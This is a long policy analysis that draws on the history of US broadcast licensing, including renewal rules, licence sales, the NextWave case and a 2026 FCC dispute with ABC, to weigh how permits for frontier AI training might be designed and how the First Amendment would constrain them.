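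A developer that lost its training permit could keep serving its existing models. This is an advantage because customers would miss an upgrade but keep their current service, so officials would have less reason to back down from withdrawing a permit. Officials would still need a separate emergency power to deal with a model that was already dangerous.

### Cloud providers and chip makers

Supporters of permits can answer many of these objections by pointing to the developer's suppliers. A cloud company can switch off a customer's chips without the customer's cooperation, and an American cloud company can do so even in its foreign data centres. A developer that rents all its chips from one provider is therefore almost as easy to shut down as a broadcaster whose transmitter officials can unplug.

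Enforcing a withdrawal through cloud providers works less well for the largest developers. Some own data centres, as Elon Musk's xAI does in Memphis, and others use several providers. Microsoft also holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, so these providers have their own interests in the outcome. Because the same chips can train one model and serve another, a provider that cut off all of a developer's chips might also shut down services to customers that officials had meant to keep running.

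Chip makers have less control over a run in progress. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, so a ban on sales to the developer would limit its next cluster but would not shut down its current one. The ban could still hurt the developer over several years as competitors bought newer chips, although smuggling and China's own chip industry weaken the threat abroad.

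To stop a 100-day training run, officials would need the cloud provider to shut it down, or direct access to the site if the developer owns it. Congress would have to require providers to act on the regulator's notice within hours, and protect them from customer lawsuits if the notice was wrong.

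## Renewal, sale and the growth of property-like rights

A broadcast licence is often a station's most valuable asset. Buyers pay far more for stations than the equipment is worth, and banks lend against a station's expected sale price. Yet the 1927 clauses that deny ownership are still law, and in May 2026 the FCC repeated that licensees are trustees "and not permanent owners". Broadcasters gained something close to property despite those clauses because licence terms grew longer, renewal became almost certain and they could choose their buyers. AI permits could become similar to property in the same way.

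### Longer terms and safer renewals

Congress limited broadcast licences to three years until 1981, when it raised the limit to five years for television and seven for radio. In 1996 it raised the limit to eight years for both. Over 24 years, a television station now faces three renewals instead of eight.

In *Broadcast License Terms* (1997), the FCC decided to give nearly every station the eight-year maximum term. NBC and other broadcasters had argued that longer terms would encourage planning and investment, and would give stations time to try untested formats. The advocacy groups Media Access Project and Center for Media Education replied that these benefits were hypothetical and that earlier deregulation had produced no evidence of them. The FCC sided with the broadcasters, mainly because Congress seemed to want the longer term and it meant less paperwork. It kept one-year licences for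 experimental stations because their work was tentative, and frontier training probably has more in common with those stations than with ordinary broadcasters.

Stations already expected renewal when licence terms were still short. In 1930 and 1931 the D.C. appeals court wrote that the regulator should not harm a station built and run in good faith "except for compelling reasons". In a 1946 opinion that NAB reprinted, the court relied on those cases to rule for WOKO in Albany, New York, which had hidden the true owner of 24 per cent of its shares. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling later the same year and let the FCC refuse the renewal. Stations could still expect renewal after that unless they had been dishonest, in which case their investment would not protect them.

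Rival applicants were a bigger threat to incumbents. When a licence expired, another company could apply for the channel, and the FCC had to compare the two. After the WHDH decision of 1969, no incumbent could be sure of winning. The FCC spent years looking for a way to reward a good record, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit accepted that such a record could weigh heavily in the incumbent's favour. Lawyers call this advantage "renewal expectancy".

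By then, few people defended the comparisons. *Broadcast License Auctions and the Demise of Public Interest Regulation* (Zlotlow 2004) describes challengers who threatened to contest a station's renewal unless it gave them something unrelated to its programmes. These threats became so common that the FCC banned side payments.

Congress ended comparisons between incumbents and rival applicants in 1996 with section 309(k) of the Communications Act. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and has no pattern of abuse from lesser ones. If the station fails that test, the FCC can still renew the licence with conditions or for a shorter term. It can refuse only after offering a hearing and finding that no mitigating factors justify a milder sanction. It may not consider whether someone else would serve the public better,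 and it cannot accept a rival's application until it has denied the incumbent's renewal.

The company that spent $300,000 challenging WPIX would have little reason to do so today. Proving the incumbent unfit would only allow it to apply for the vacant channel, and it would probably have to bid at auction. Viewers can still object to a renewal, but rival applicants, who had the most money to spend on a challenge, now have little reason to mount one.

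Section 309(k) would be a poor model for AI because it bases renewal on how a station behaved during its last term. That is sensible when the next term will be much the same, but an AI developer could meet every condition of its last permit and then propose a training run ten times as large. Under a rule like section 309(k), the regulator would have to approve that run based on the developer's record with a weaker model.

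### Sales and lenders

A broadcaster can sell its licence with the FCC's consent. Under section 310(d), as printed by govinfo, the FCC must find that the sale serves the public interest, and must examine the buyer as if it were applying for the licence itself. The same requirements apply to anyone who buys control of the company that holds the licence. But the FCC is not allowed to consider whether a different buyer would be better.

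Congress added that restriction in 1952. For several years the FCC had used the AVCO procedure, which, according to a court opinion on Justia, let it veto a sale if another interested person was better qualified than the chosen buyer. Since then the seller has picked its own successor. Zlotlow objects that this undermined the hearings in which the FCC had chosen the original licensee. The winner could sell to a company that had never been compared with other applicants, and the buyer took over the winner's expectation of renewal.

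For decades the FCC also maintained that a buyer was paying for the station and not for the licence. It abandoned that position in 1988, when its *Bill Welch* decision allowed the holder of a permit for unbuilt facilities to sell it at a profit. The FCC reasoned that Congress had meant to stop licensees from claiming frequencies against the government, not from profiting on a private sale. A licence could therefore sell for millions even though it gave its holder no ownership claim against the government.

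The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland's *In Re Ridgely Communications, Inc* (1992) gives a rough idea of how much of a station's price can be for its licence. Ridgely sold two radio stations in Columbia, South Carolina, for $2.55 million, and argued that their physical assets would bring only $750,000 in a forced sale. On that figure, about 71 per cent of the price was for the licences and other intangible assets, such as the stations' reputation. Ridgely had a motive to value the physical assets low, because it hoped to keep everything except equipment out of its bank's reach. Weil's *Tenth Circuit Grants Creditor a License to Take a Security Interest* reports that another bankrupt company, Tracy Broadcasting, estimated its licence at $950,000, which made it the company's most valuable asset.

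The FCC does not let a lender take a licence as security, since a bank that could seize the licence would have power over the station. Lenders got round this by taking a claim on the money from any future sale. The judge upheld such a claim by Ridgely's bank, which was owed more than $4.3 million, but stressed that the bank could neither seize the licences nor force a sale.

Other judges disagreed. In 2010 a federal court ruled in Tracy's case that the lender's claim failed unless the station had signed a sale agreement before going bankrupt, which stations almost never do. By then lenders had relied on these claims for more than 20 years, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *Lending to a Broadcaster*. The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision in 2012 and held that a broadcaster may pledge the economic value of its licence.

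Lending against the proceeds of a future licence sale makes revocation harder. If the FCC revokes the licence, there are no sale proceeds to repay the loan, and the bank loses money because of misconduct it had no part in. The bank therefore has its own reason to argue for a fine or a supervised sale instead.

### NextWave and the price of cancelling a licence

In 1993 Congress let the FCC auction mobile phone licences, and in 1997 it extended auctions to new commercial broadcast licences. NextWave, a start-up, won 63 mobile licences with bids of about $4.74 billion and agreed to pay in instalments. Under its terms, each licence would cancel automatically if NextWave missed a payment.

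The value of NextWave's licences had fallen below $1 billion before the FCC issued them, according to a bankruptcy court. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 and stopped paying for the licences. It later offered the remaining $4.3 billion in one payment, but the FCC replied that the licences had already been cancelled automatically, and it prepared to auction them again.

In *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court let the bankrupt company keep its licences. The Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. The FCC said it also had a regulatory purpose, but Justice Scalia answered that an agency nearly always has one, so an exception for regulatory motives would leave the rule with almost no effect. Only Justice Breyer dissented. UPI (2003) reported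 that the ruling would cost the government the billions it could have raised from a second auction.

The Court interpreted one section of bankruptcy law and left the FCC free to revoke a licence for lying, crime or breach of its rules. Zlotlow therefore goes too far when he reads the case as a sign that the FCC can no longer freely revoke a licence it has sold, and concludes that it would have to compensate the holder. He is more persuasive in his general point that a company that has paid the government billions for a licence can more reasonably expect to keep it than one that received it free.

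The same section of the Bankruptcy Code covers permits, so it would apply to permits for AI training. A regulator could not withdraw a bankrupt developer's permit just because the developer owed it fees. It could withdraw the permit if the developer had dismissed the staff who guarded its model weights, but it would need to prove that breach rather than rely on the unpaid fees.

### Paying stations to leave

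By 2012 Congress wanted to move some television frequencies to mobile broadband. It chose to pay for the licences, though it could have told the FCC to let them lapse, as the FRC had done in the 1920s. Television stations offered to give up their channels for a price, and wireless companies and others bid for the frequencies this would free.

According to the FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017), the winning bidders offered $19.77 billion for the frequencies. The stations received $10.05 billion, and at least $7.3 billion went to reduce the federal deficit. TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion* (2017) counted 175 winning stations, which comes to an average of about $57 million each. Only 12 of them were to go off the air, while 30 moved to a less desirable band and 133 planned to share another station's channel.

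The government had originally given most of these frequencies away, but many of the stations' owners had bought their licences from an earlier owner at market price. The profit from the gift had gone to whoever sold first, and the current owners would have suffered a real loss if the FCC had taken their channels for nothing. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the "transitional gains trap". It makes a privilege hard to withdraw even when nobody is still making unusual profits from it.

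The FCC could still move a station without buying its frequency, so the auction did not show that stations owned their frequencies in law. Stations took part voluntarily, and 987 had to change channels in the reorganisation that followed. Most of those received no payment for the old channel and could claim only their moving costs, from a $1.75 billion fund shared with cable and satellite companies. Congress chose to pay stations because it found that an easier way to clear the band.

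### Wheeler's warning, and the case for security

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that licensing came to protect licence holders more than the public. He says that only the chosen companies could take part, so they faced little competition and had less reason to innovate. He adds that their licences made them rich, and that they used the resulting political power to weaken their obligations. He expects a licence for the largest AI developers to become a similar "golden ticket", and would prefer a new agency that set standards for everyone who offers AI.

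Rising licence values support him, as does section 309(k), which Congress wrote to favour incumbents. But spectrum licences exclude competitors to prevent interference, whereas an AI permit need not exclude anybody. If every developer that met the safety conditions could get a permit, holding one would be more like passing a building inspection than owning a scarce asset.

Wheeler also warns of "pirate AI", the unlicensed use of freely available models. He quotes the claim in a leaked Google memo that one person with a good laptop could now do work that once needed a major research organisation. That was plausible for adapting an existing model, but training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips. Permits would not cover small models. This is a reason to have other rules for those models, but only a weak reason to leave the largest training runs unlicensed.

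The case for secure licences is that a company will spend more on equipment if it expects to go on using it, and will have less to fear from an official who dislikes it if it expects renewal. In 1997 the FCC supported the investment claim with reasoning but no figures. Bank lending is better evidence, since for decades banks lent to stations based on what their licences would sell for. Any protection from officials came from the same rules that weakened the public interest standard, since Section 309(k) makes it harder both to punish bad stations and to bully good ones.

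### How long an AI permit should last

Congress could require a permit for each training run, license the company for a fixed term, or approve the company once with no expiry date. The table assumes a developer that trains continuously for six years in 100-day runs.

| | Permit for each run | Two-year company licence | Standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in six years | About 22 | 3 | 1 |
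| Investment | A refusal costs one run, but every run is at risk | The developer can plan about seven runs, then risks losing everything at renewal | Safest for the holder |
| Entry by new firms | Newcomers and incumbents face the same review each time | One demanding review, then time to build a record | Newcomers must meet current standards, while incumbents keep approvals from an easier time |
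| The regulator's leverage | Frequent, and cheap to use | Strong on paper, but so severe that officials may rarely use it | Officials must build a case for withdrawal |

A broadcast-style licence of eight years would be far too long for frontier AI training. It would cover 29 consecutive training runs of 100 days each. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 4,000-fold during the term, so a compute limit set at the start would mean almost nothing by the end. Over two years, the compute needed would fall eightfold, which a regulator could handle by changing the licence conditions once or twice.

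Requiring a permit for each training run would give officials the most control but make planning harder for developers. Even if officials refused only 2 per cent of applications, a developer that submitted 22 would have a 36 per cent chance of at least one refusal. A 30-day review that left 29,000 chips idle would also waste about $42 million, at $2 an hour for each chip. The developer could avoid most of that cost by applying during its previous run, if it already knew what it wanted to train next.

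A permit for each run could also become an open-ended approval by accident, because a developer that kept training a model after release might never end the run. The permit would need an expiry date or a fixed limit on computation.

The most promising arrangement combines a company licence of about two years with a quick approval for each large run. The licence would cover things that change slowly, such as security, staff and internal oversight, and the approval would cover what was new about the run. Officials could then refuse one dangerous run without closing the whole company, which would make them more likely to use that power. Developers would have to complete two sets of paperwork, which would burden newcomers most. If the reviews cost $5 million in total, they would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar run but 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run.

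### Mergers and protection from competitors

If a company buys a developer in the middle of a training run, it acquires the chips, the staff and the half-trained weights. Officials approved the run because they trusted the old managers to keep those weights secure, so they should check the new managers too. A statute that banned only the transfer of permits would not cover such a purchase, because the buyer can acquire the developer's shares while the same legal entity keeps the permit. Section 310(d) also covers changes of control, and an AI statute could copy that part almost word for word.

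Some deals would still escape review. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to use its technology without buying the company. That deal would not have transferred a permit, much as the Anchorage television deal did not transfer a licence. But Microsoft would have needed its own permit to train a large model, and officials could have examined it then.

Congress could also safely copy the ban on comparing a proposed buyer with other possible buyers. The FCC had a reason to look for the best buyer because only one company could have the channel, but when permits are unlimited, a better-qualified company can get its own. The ban would also stop officials from steering a struggling developer towards a buyer they favoured, though they could still reject a careless buyer.

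Whether permits protected their holders from competition would depend mostly on how many the regulator issued. If a qualified newcomer could get a permit in six months at a cost of $20 million, nobody would pay more for an existing permit than $20 million plus the value of a six-month head start. If Congress allowed only ten permits, that ceiling would disappear, and each permit would be worth whatever the eleventh company would pay to get in. A cap on total training compute would have a similar effect if developers could trade their shares of it.

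Even without a cap, incumbents would have reason to support expensive conditions that they already met. A newcomer with a permit would also need chips, often from cloud companies that compete with it or have invested in its rivals. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler recalls that concentration in broadcasting rose sharply after the 1996 act, though Congress had meant to promote competition. He proposes requiring companies that control essential inputs, including computing power, to offer them on fair and equal terms. This would probably help new frontier developers more than a cheaper permit would. Permit holders would still compete with foreign developers and with models too small to need a permit.

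### Drafting against the drift

A clause that denied any property right would be worth including, but the Radio Act had three overlapping versions and a market grew up anyway. Congress had a similar experience with pollution. In 1990 it declared that an allowance to emit sulphur dioxide was not a property right, and power companies traded the allowances for years. Such a clause helps the government in court and does little to stop buyers, lenders and officials from treating a permit as an asset. Other choices would do more:

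- **Make the developer prove its case at every renewal.** Past approvals would count as evidence of good management but would create no presumption about a larger run. The cost is uncertainty, and lenders would charge for it.
- **Do not auction permits.** A fee that covered the cost of review, payable before the run began, would avoid both NextWave's unpaid instalments and the argument that the holder had bought something. The Treasury would give up whatever an auction might have raised.
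- **Ban sales of the permit by itself.** An FCC rule for other radio licences lets the agency demand proof that the seller did not acquire the licence mainly to resell it at a profit. A stricter AI rule would cancel the permit when control changed, and let a run continue for perhaps 60 days while officials examined the buyer. Some mergers would fall through, including a few that would have rescued a failing developer.
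- **Bar lenders from claiming the value of the permit.** This would cost AI developers less than it would cost broadcasters. In the Ridgely sale, equipment accounted for perhaps 29 per cent of the price, whereas a developer's chips are valuable to many other companies and make good security on their own.
- **Exempt the permit from the bankruptcy rule.** In *NextWave*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had expressly exempted some agricultural programmes, so it could do the same for AI. Creditors would then have less hope of keeping a bankrupt developer in business, and might cut off credit sooner.

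Congress would also have to decide whether to compensate developers when officials want to end permits for reasons other than misconduct. Offering compensation, as it did to television stations in 2017, would reduce developers' resistance but give them a reason to collect permits in the hope of selling them back. If Congress decided against compensation, it would need to say so before the first developer borrowed money on the assumption that its permit would last.

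## Political pressure through licensing, and the First Amendment

The FCC renews nearly every broadcast licence and rarely revokes one. Yet in April 2026 it put the licences of eight ABC television stations in doubt without finding that any of them had broken a rule. An official who controls a permit can influence its holder just by reconsidering whether the holder deserves it, and an AI regulator would have the same power over developers.

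### Pressure without a penalty

A station's owner can't tell from the public interest standard which programmes would lead to the loss of its licence, so the owner has to guess. Suppose a station is worth $500 million, and its owner thinks one programme raises the chance of losing the licence by one in a thousand. The programme then has an expected cost of $500,000, and the owner may drop it even though the FCC would almost certainly have done nothing.

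Legal costs add to the pressure. Mergers do too, because the FCC has no binding deadline to approve or reject a sale. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS and needed FCC approval for its merger with Skydance, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over a *60 Minutes* interview. The FCC approved the merger about three weeks later, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger, and outsiders can't prove otherwise.

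Informal warnings are even harder to challenge. In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel commented on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, TEGNA, for $6.2 billion, but said it had decided alone to drop the programme. The FCC had issued no order that anyone could appeal.

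Delay can also protect a station. In January 2025 Carr revived complaints that his predecessor had dismissed against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, but not the one against Fox's station in Philadelphia. The group behind that complaint later accused the FCC of avoiding judicial review (Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*). The FCC asked the court not to force a decision and denied that it was stalling (Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*).

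The Supreme Court has long treated some informal pressure as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), it ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But someone has to sue to enforce these limits, and a company that has just given in to get a merger approved has little reason to do so.

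### The order to ABC

On 28 April 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal by 28 May. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) called such orders extremely rare. ABC's later complaint (2026) listed how early each application was. On average, the stations had to apply 4.2 years early. The licence for WTVD in Durham, North Carolina, ran until December 2028, and the one for WPVI in Philadelphia until August 2031.

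FCC rules let the agency demand an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The FCC was already investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, amounted to unlawful discrimination. Disney saw a different motive, since Trump had been calling for ABC to fire Kimmel, who had recently joked about Trump and his wife.

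ABC's New York station filed "under protest" and wrote that the FCC had not demanded early renewal in more than five decades (TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as ‘Unconstitutional Retaliation’*). This is slightly wrong, because the FCC had issued a similar order to the company Bridge News one day before its order to ABC. But ABC also wrote that the FCC had never demanded simultaneous applications from a group of network-owned stations.

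On the day the applications were due, the FCC published its notice reminding broadcasters of their duties. It reasoned that a television station gets free and exclusive use of a channel for which other companies would pay billions, and owes service to its community in return. It listed early renewal among its possible responses to a station that fell short, citing its order to ABC. It promised to make broadcasters fulfil the duty or to give the privilege to someone who would.

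In the notice, the FCC created no new rule and mostly described powers it already had. A station's lawyer could learn from it what the FCC might do, but very little about which programmes would lead it to act. The FCC acknowledged limits on its authority and cited the statutory ban on censorship, but did not explain what the ban protected. It also did not mention that Congress had barred it from considering other applicants for a station's licence until it had refused to renew the incumbent's.

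That summer a coalition of conservative groups asked the FCC to reject ABC's renewal applications on grounds of bias, according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group. TechFreedom opposed the petitions to deny renewal. It argued in *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that the FCC could not refuse renewal over its employment rules without fair notice of what they required, and that courts apply the notice requirement more strictly when speech is at risk. In *Comments on ABC Early License Renewal* (Leventoff, Sanders et al., 2026), four civil liberties groups cited the order's timing as evidence of retaliation.

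Meanwhile, ABC's lawyers said the network was already changing what it aired. It put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, its daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. In July ABC kept a presidential address off its main network but streamed it online, which its lawyers said it would not have done without the pressure. These examples come from NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). ABC had an interest in describing its choices this way, but networks don't readily admit in court that politics shaped their programming.

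### The lawsuit and the injunction

Disney, ABC and the stations sued on 18 August, alleging "a retaliatory campaign" (CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026)). Two days later, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ordered that if the FCC sent any of the licences to a hearing, both sides must appear in her courtroom the next business day (docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*).

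The FCC's defence, set out in the FCC's *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), had three main parts:

- **Motive.** After a year of investigation, Disney's answers were still deficient, so the FCC used a rule that exists to help investigations. Carr had said repeatedly that he had not made up his mind.
- **Forum.** Congress sends challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts, so a district judge had no jurisdiction.
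- **Harm.** The stations could keep broadcasting throughout the renewal proceeding, even if it led to a hearing.

Carr told reporters on 30 September that Disney had sued "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*). At the hearing a week later, ABC's lawyer compared waiting for the FCC's decision to sitting with one's "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, 2026, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*). AliKhan let both sides file further arguments about what other tools the FCC had for getting documents from Disney. If it had other tools, it would be harder to call eight early renewals "essential".

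On 25 November AliKhan refused to dismiss the case and granted a preliminary injunction against the early review. She found that ABC and Disney were likely to prove retaliation and that it was "not a close case". She granted ABC's request only in part, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026).

AliKhan answered the argument about harm by reasoning that losing a licence would be so serious that even starting the process early could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She relied heavily on public statements to determine motive. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions, and concluded that Carr had treated the president's words as "marching orders".

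That evidence made ABC's case unusually easy to prove. A chairman might well have succeeded with the same order and the same explanation about missing documents if he had said nothing in public, so the ruling protects broadcasters less against officials who don't disclose what they are doing.

The ruling also leaves much undecided. A preliminary injunction depends on what a party is likely to prove, and AliKhan has not held a trial. She did not rule on whether Disney discriminated, and she accepted that the FCC may still enforce the law. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, complained, correctly, that the ruling didn't answer whether ABC was meeting the public interest standard (Fondacaro (2026), in *Liberal Federal Judge Sneaks in Preliminary Injunction Against FCC*). The FCC will face that question anyway when the first licence comes up for renewal in 2028.

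Two days after the ruling, Carr told CNBC that the judge had got "the facts and the law wrong", according to DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026). On 30 November, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reported that the FCC would appeal, but not that it had filed an appeal. The FCC's best argument may be the one about forum, because an appeals court could accept it without defending anything Trump or Carr had said. If the court did, broadcasters would have to wait until the FCC ruled against them before going to court.

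### Two readings of the ABC case

Some critics want to take away the FCC's discretion. TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning think tank, argues that "the process here is the punishment" and wants the FCC to abandon its policy against news distortion (TechFreedom's *The FCC's Jawboning Campaign Against ABC Violates the First Amendment*). Thomas Hazlett goes further, favoring ownership of frequencies. If stations owned their frequencies, they would have no licence renewals to fear, and the FCC would have no licensing decisions in which to apply the public interest standard.

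Carr's defenders appeal to the bargain the FCC described in its notice. They argue that if the FCC could never ask whether a station had served its community, the station would keep its free channel and owe nothing in return. On this view, the FCC may fairly review a network that airs one party's candidates and mocks the other party's president.

One can also accept the bargain and reject this use of it, which I find the most persuasive position. Public Knowledge, where Harold Feld defends the public interest standard, joined the libertarian Cato Institute and others in a brief supporting ABC. Owning frequencies would have protected ABC from this particular order, but officials have other ways to punish a company. For example, Trump's order cutting off federal money to the public broadcasters NPR and PBS had nothing to do with who owned a frequency. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled on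 that order and, quoting an earlier ruling on a law firm, called it "another lever in the President's arsenal" (*NPR v. Trump Opinion and order* (2026)).

### Whether training and weights are speech

The NPR ruling also contains the most important principle for AI, which is that the government may refuse someone a valuable benefit for many reasons, but not to punish speech it dislikes. Officials therefore could not withdraw a training permit because a developer's chief executive had criticised the president, even if the permit were called a privilege. The First Amendment protects AI companies' lobbying, published research and public arguments with officials, whatever courts decide about the models themselves.

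The closest precedents for the models concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

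In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, so the court applied a more lenient test than it would have for a ban on ideas.

A training permit looks much more like the DVD case. Nobody reads a model's weights to learn the developer's opinions, and a private training run communicates nothing to anyone. The argument for First Amendment protection is stronger when a developer publishes the weights for researchers to study, which is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. Even then, the government would say it was regulating what people could do with the model.

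Developers have a good counterargument. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Ink expresses nothing either, but taxing it burdened the press. Because the first $100,000 of materials each year was exempt, only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and the Court worried that officials could use such a tax against a few publishers. A compute threshold combined with a revenue test would also single out a handful of companies. The government would need to show that it chose them because of danger, a justification Minnesota could not offer for taxing ink.

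### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

Courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech at that early stage, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

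In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media company expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what users see. Justice Barrett asked whether this would still be true if the company left the decision to an AI. A developer that trains a model to follow a written set of values has some claim to be expressing those values. The claim is weaker for an answer the developer neither intended nor foresaw.

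Users may have the stronger right. People who ask a model about abortion or tariffs are seeking information, and a government that controlled the answers would be interfering with what they could read, even if the model had no rights and its developer had not intended the answer to express anything.

### Whether a permit would be a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Requiring permission to release a model would look more like a prior restraint than requiring permission to train it, because release is when the public can read the model's output.

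The Supreme Court has required stricter procedures for permit systems in which officials review the content of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the state required its censors' approval before a cinema could show a film. The Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed time, either approve the film or go to court to stop it, and must prove there that the law does not protect it. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for gatherings of more than 50 people in a park. Because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say, the Court did not require those procedures, but it did require standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion and allow judges to review their decisions.

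A training permit based on security and computation would resemble the park permit. If officials read a model's answers to decide whether the public should have the model, their role would be closer to the film censor's, and they might have to prove their case in court each time.

The table sorts possible conditions on that basis. No court has ruled on any of them as a condition of an AI training permit.

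| Condition | What officials would examine | Likely First Amendment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secure | Access lists, logs, outgoing traffic | Very little |
| Stay within a compute limit | Chips and running time | Small, unless the limit singles out a disfavoured company |
| Test for help with biological weapons or hacking | What the model enables a user to do | Moderate; officials need evidence of danger and a narrow test |
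| Prevent "misinformation" or "manipulation" | Whether answers are true or fair | Serious |
| Be politically neutral | The model's opinions | Probably fatal |

The third row will cause the most argument. Officials running a weapons test have to read what the model writes, but they can judge success without deciding whether they agree with it. For example, they can ask whether a biologist following the model's instructions would get further than one using a search engine. A persuasion test is harder to keep neutral because the tester has to choose what the model will argue for.

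A permit could plausibly require political neutrality. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, because a developer that loses the sale can still offer its model to everyone else. If officials made the same standards a condition of a permit, a developer that rejected them could not train the model at all.

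### Claims of punishment in 2026

The best-documented claim that officials punished an AI developer for its views involves procurement. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for stating its position publicly.

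The government answered that it was choosing its own suppliers and could not depend on one that might restrict a military system. Anthropic did not win in every court. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The release restrictions came next, starting with Anthropic in June. That sequence is suspicious, but Mythos's hacking ability gave the government a plausible security reason, and it soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit a launch as well.

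On those facts, security concerns explain the restrictions at least as well as a wish to punish does. Outsiders cannot properly test either explanation, because the administration has not published the rules it applies. If a third developer got quick approval for an equally dangerous model, outsiders would have no standard for comparing the decisions. A government that was treating every company fairly would benefit from publishing its rules.

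### Which safeguards worked for broadcasters

Radio law has banned government censorship since 1927, but the ban by itself has done little. It did not save Robert Shuler's station in 1932 or stop the order to ABC, and AliKhan's injunction rests on the First Amendment instead. An AI statute could be more specific and forbid officials to consider a model's political opinions or the developer's statements about public policy, but a developer would still have to prove that officials had considered them.

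Narrow grounds for refusing renewal gave broadcasters more protection from political pressure. Congress limited those grounds in 1996, which helps explain why the FCC turned to an employment investigation. But "public interest" is still among the tests, and the early-renewal rule let officials choose when to apply it. An AI regulator should be able to reopen a permit early only on specific evidence, such as a missing log or a test result above a stated limit, though officials would then be slower to act on dangers the rules did not anticipate.

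Deadlines would matter a great deal to a developer with idle chips, and the FCC's record shows what happens without them. It is hard to decide what should happen if officials miss one. Under the MONITOR Act's default, the developer could not release its model, so an official who disliked the company could block the release by doing nothing. If silence meant approval, an overworked regulator could let a dangerous run go ahead. Congress could instead let the developer go to a judge the day after the deadline, and require the regulator to explain the delay or decide within a week.

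A multi-member agency is supposed to make it harder for one person to abuse a power. The FCC has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three, but in November 2026 only three were filled, by two Republicans and one Democrat. The ABC order came from bureau staff, so the commissioners did not have to vote on it. The Democrat, Anna Gomez, criticised the review and later called the FCC "a paper tiger". Her dissent helped to inform the public, but she could not stop the review. In April she had also accused the FCC, in *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (FCC, 2026), of approving the Nexstar–TEGNA merger in a way designed to avoid the courts.

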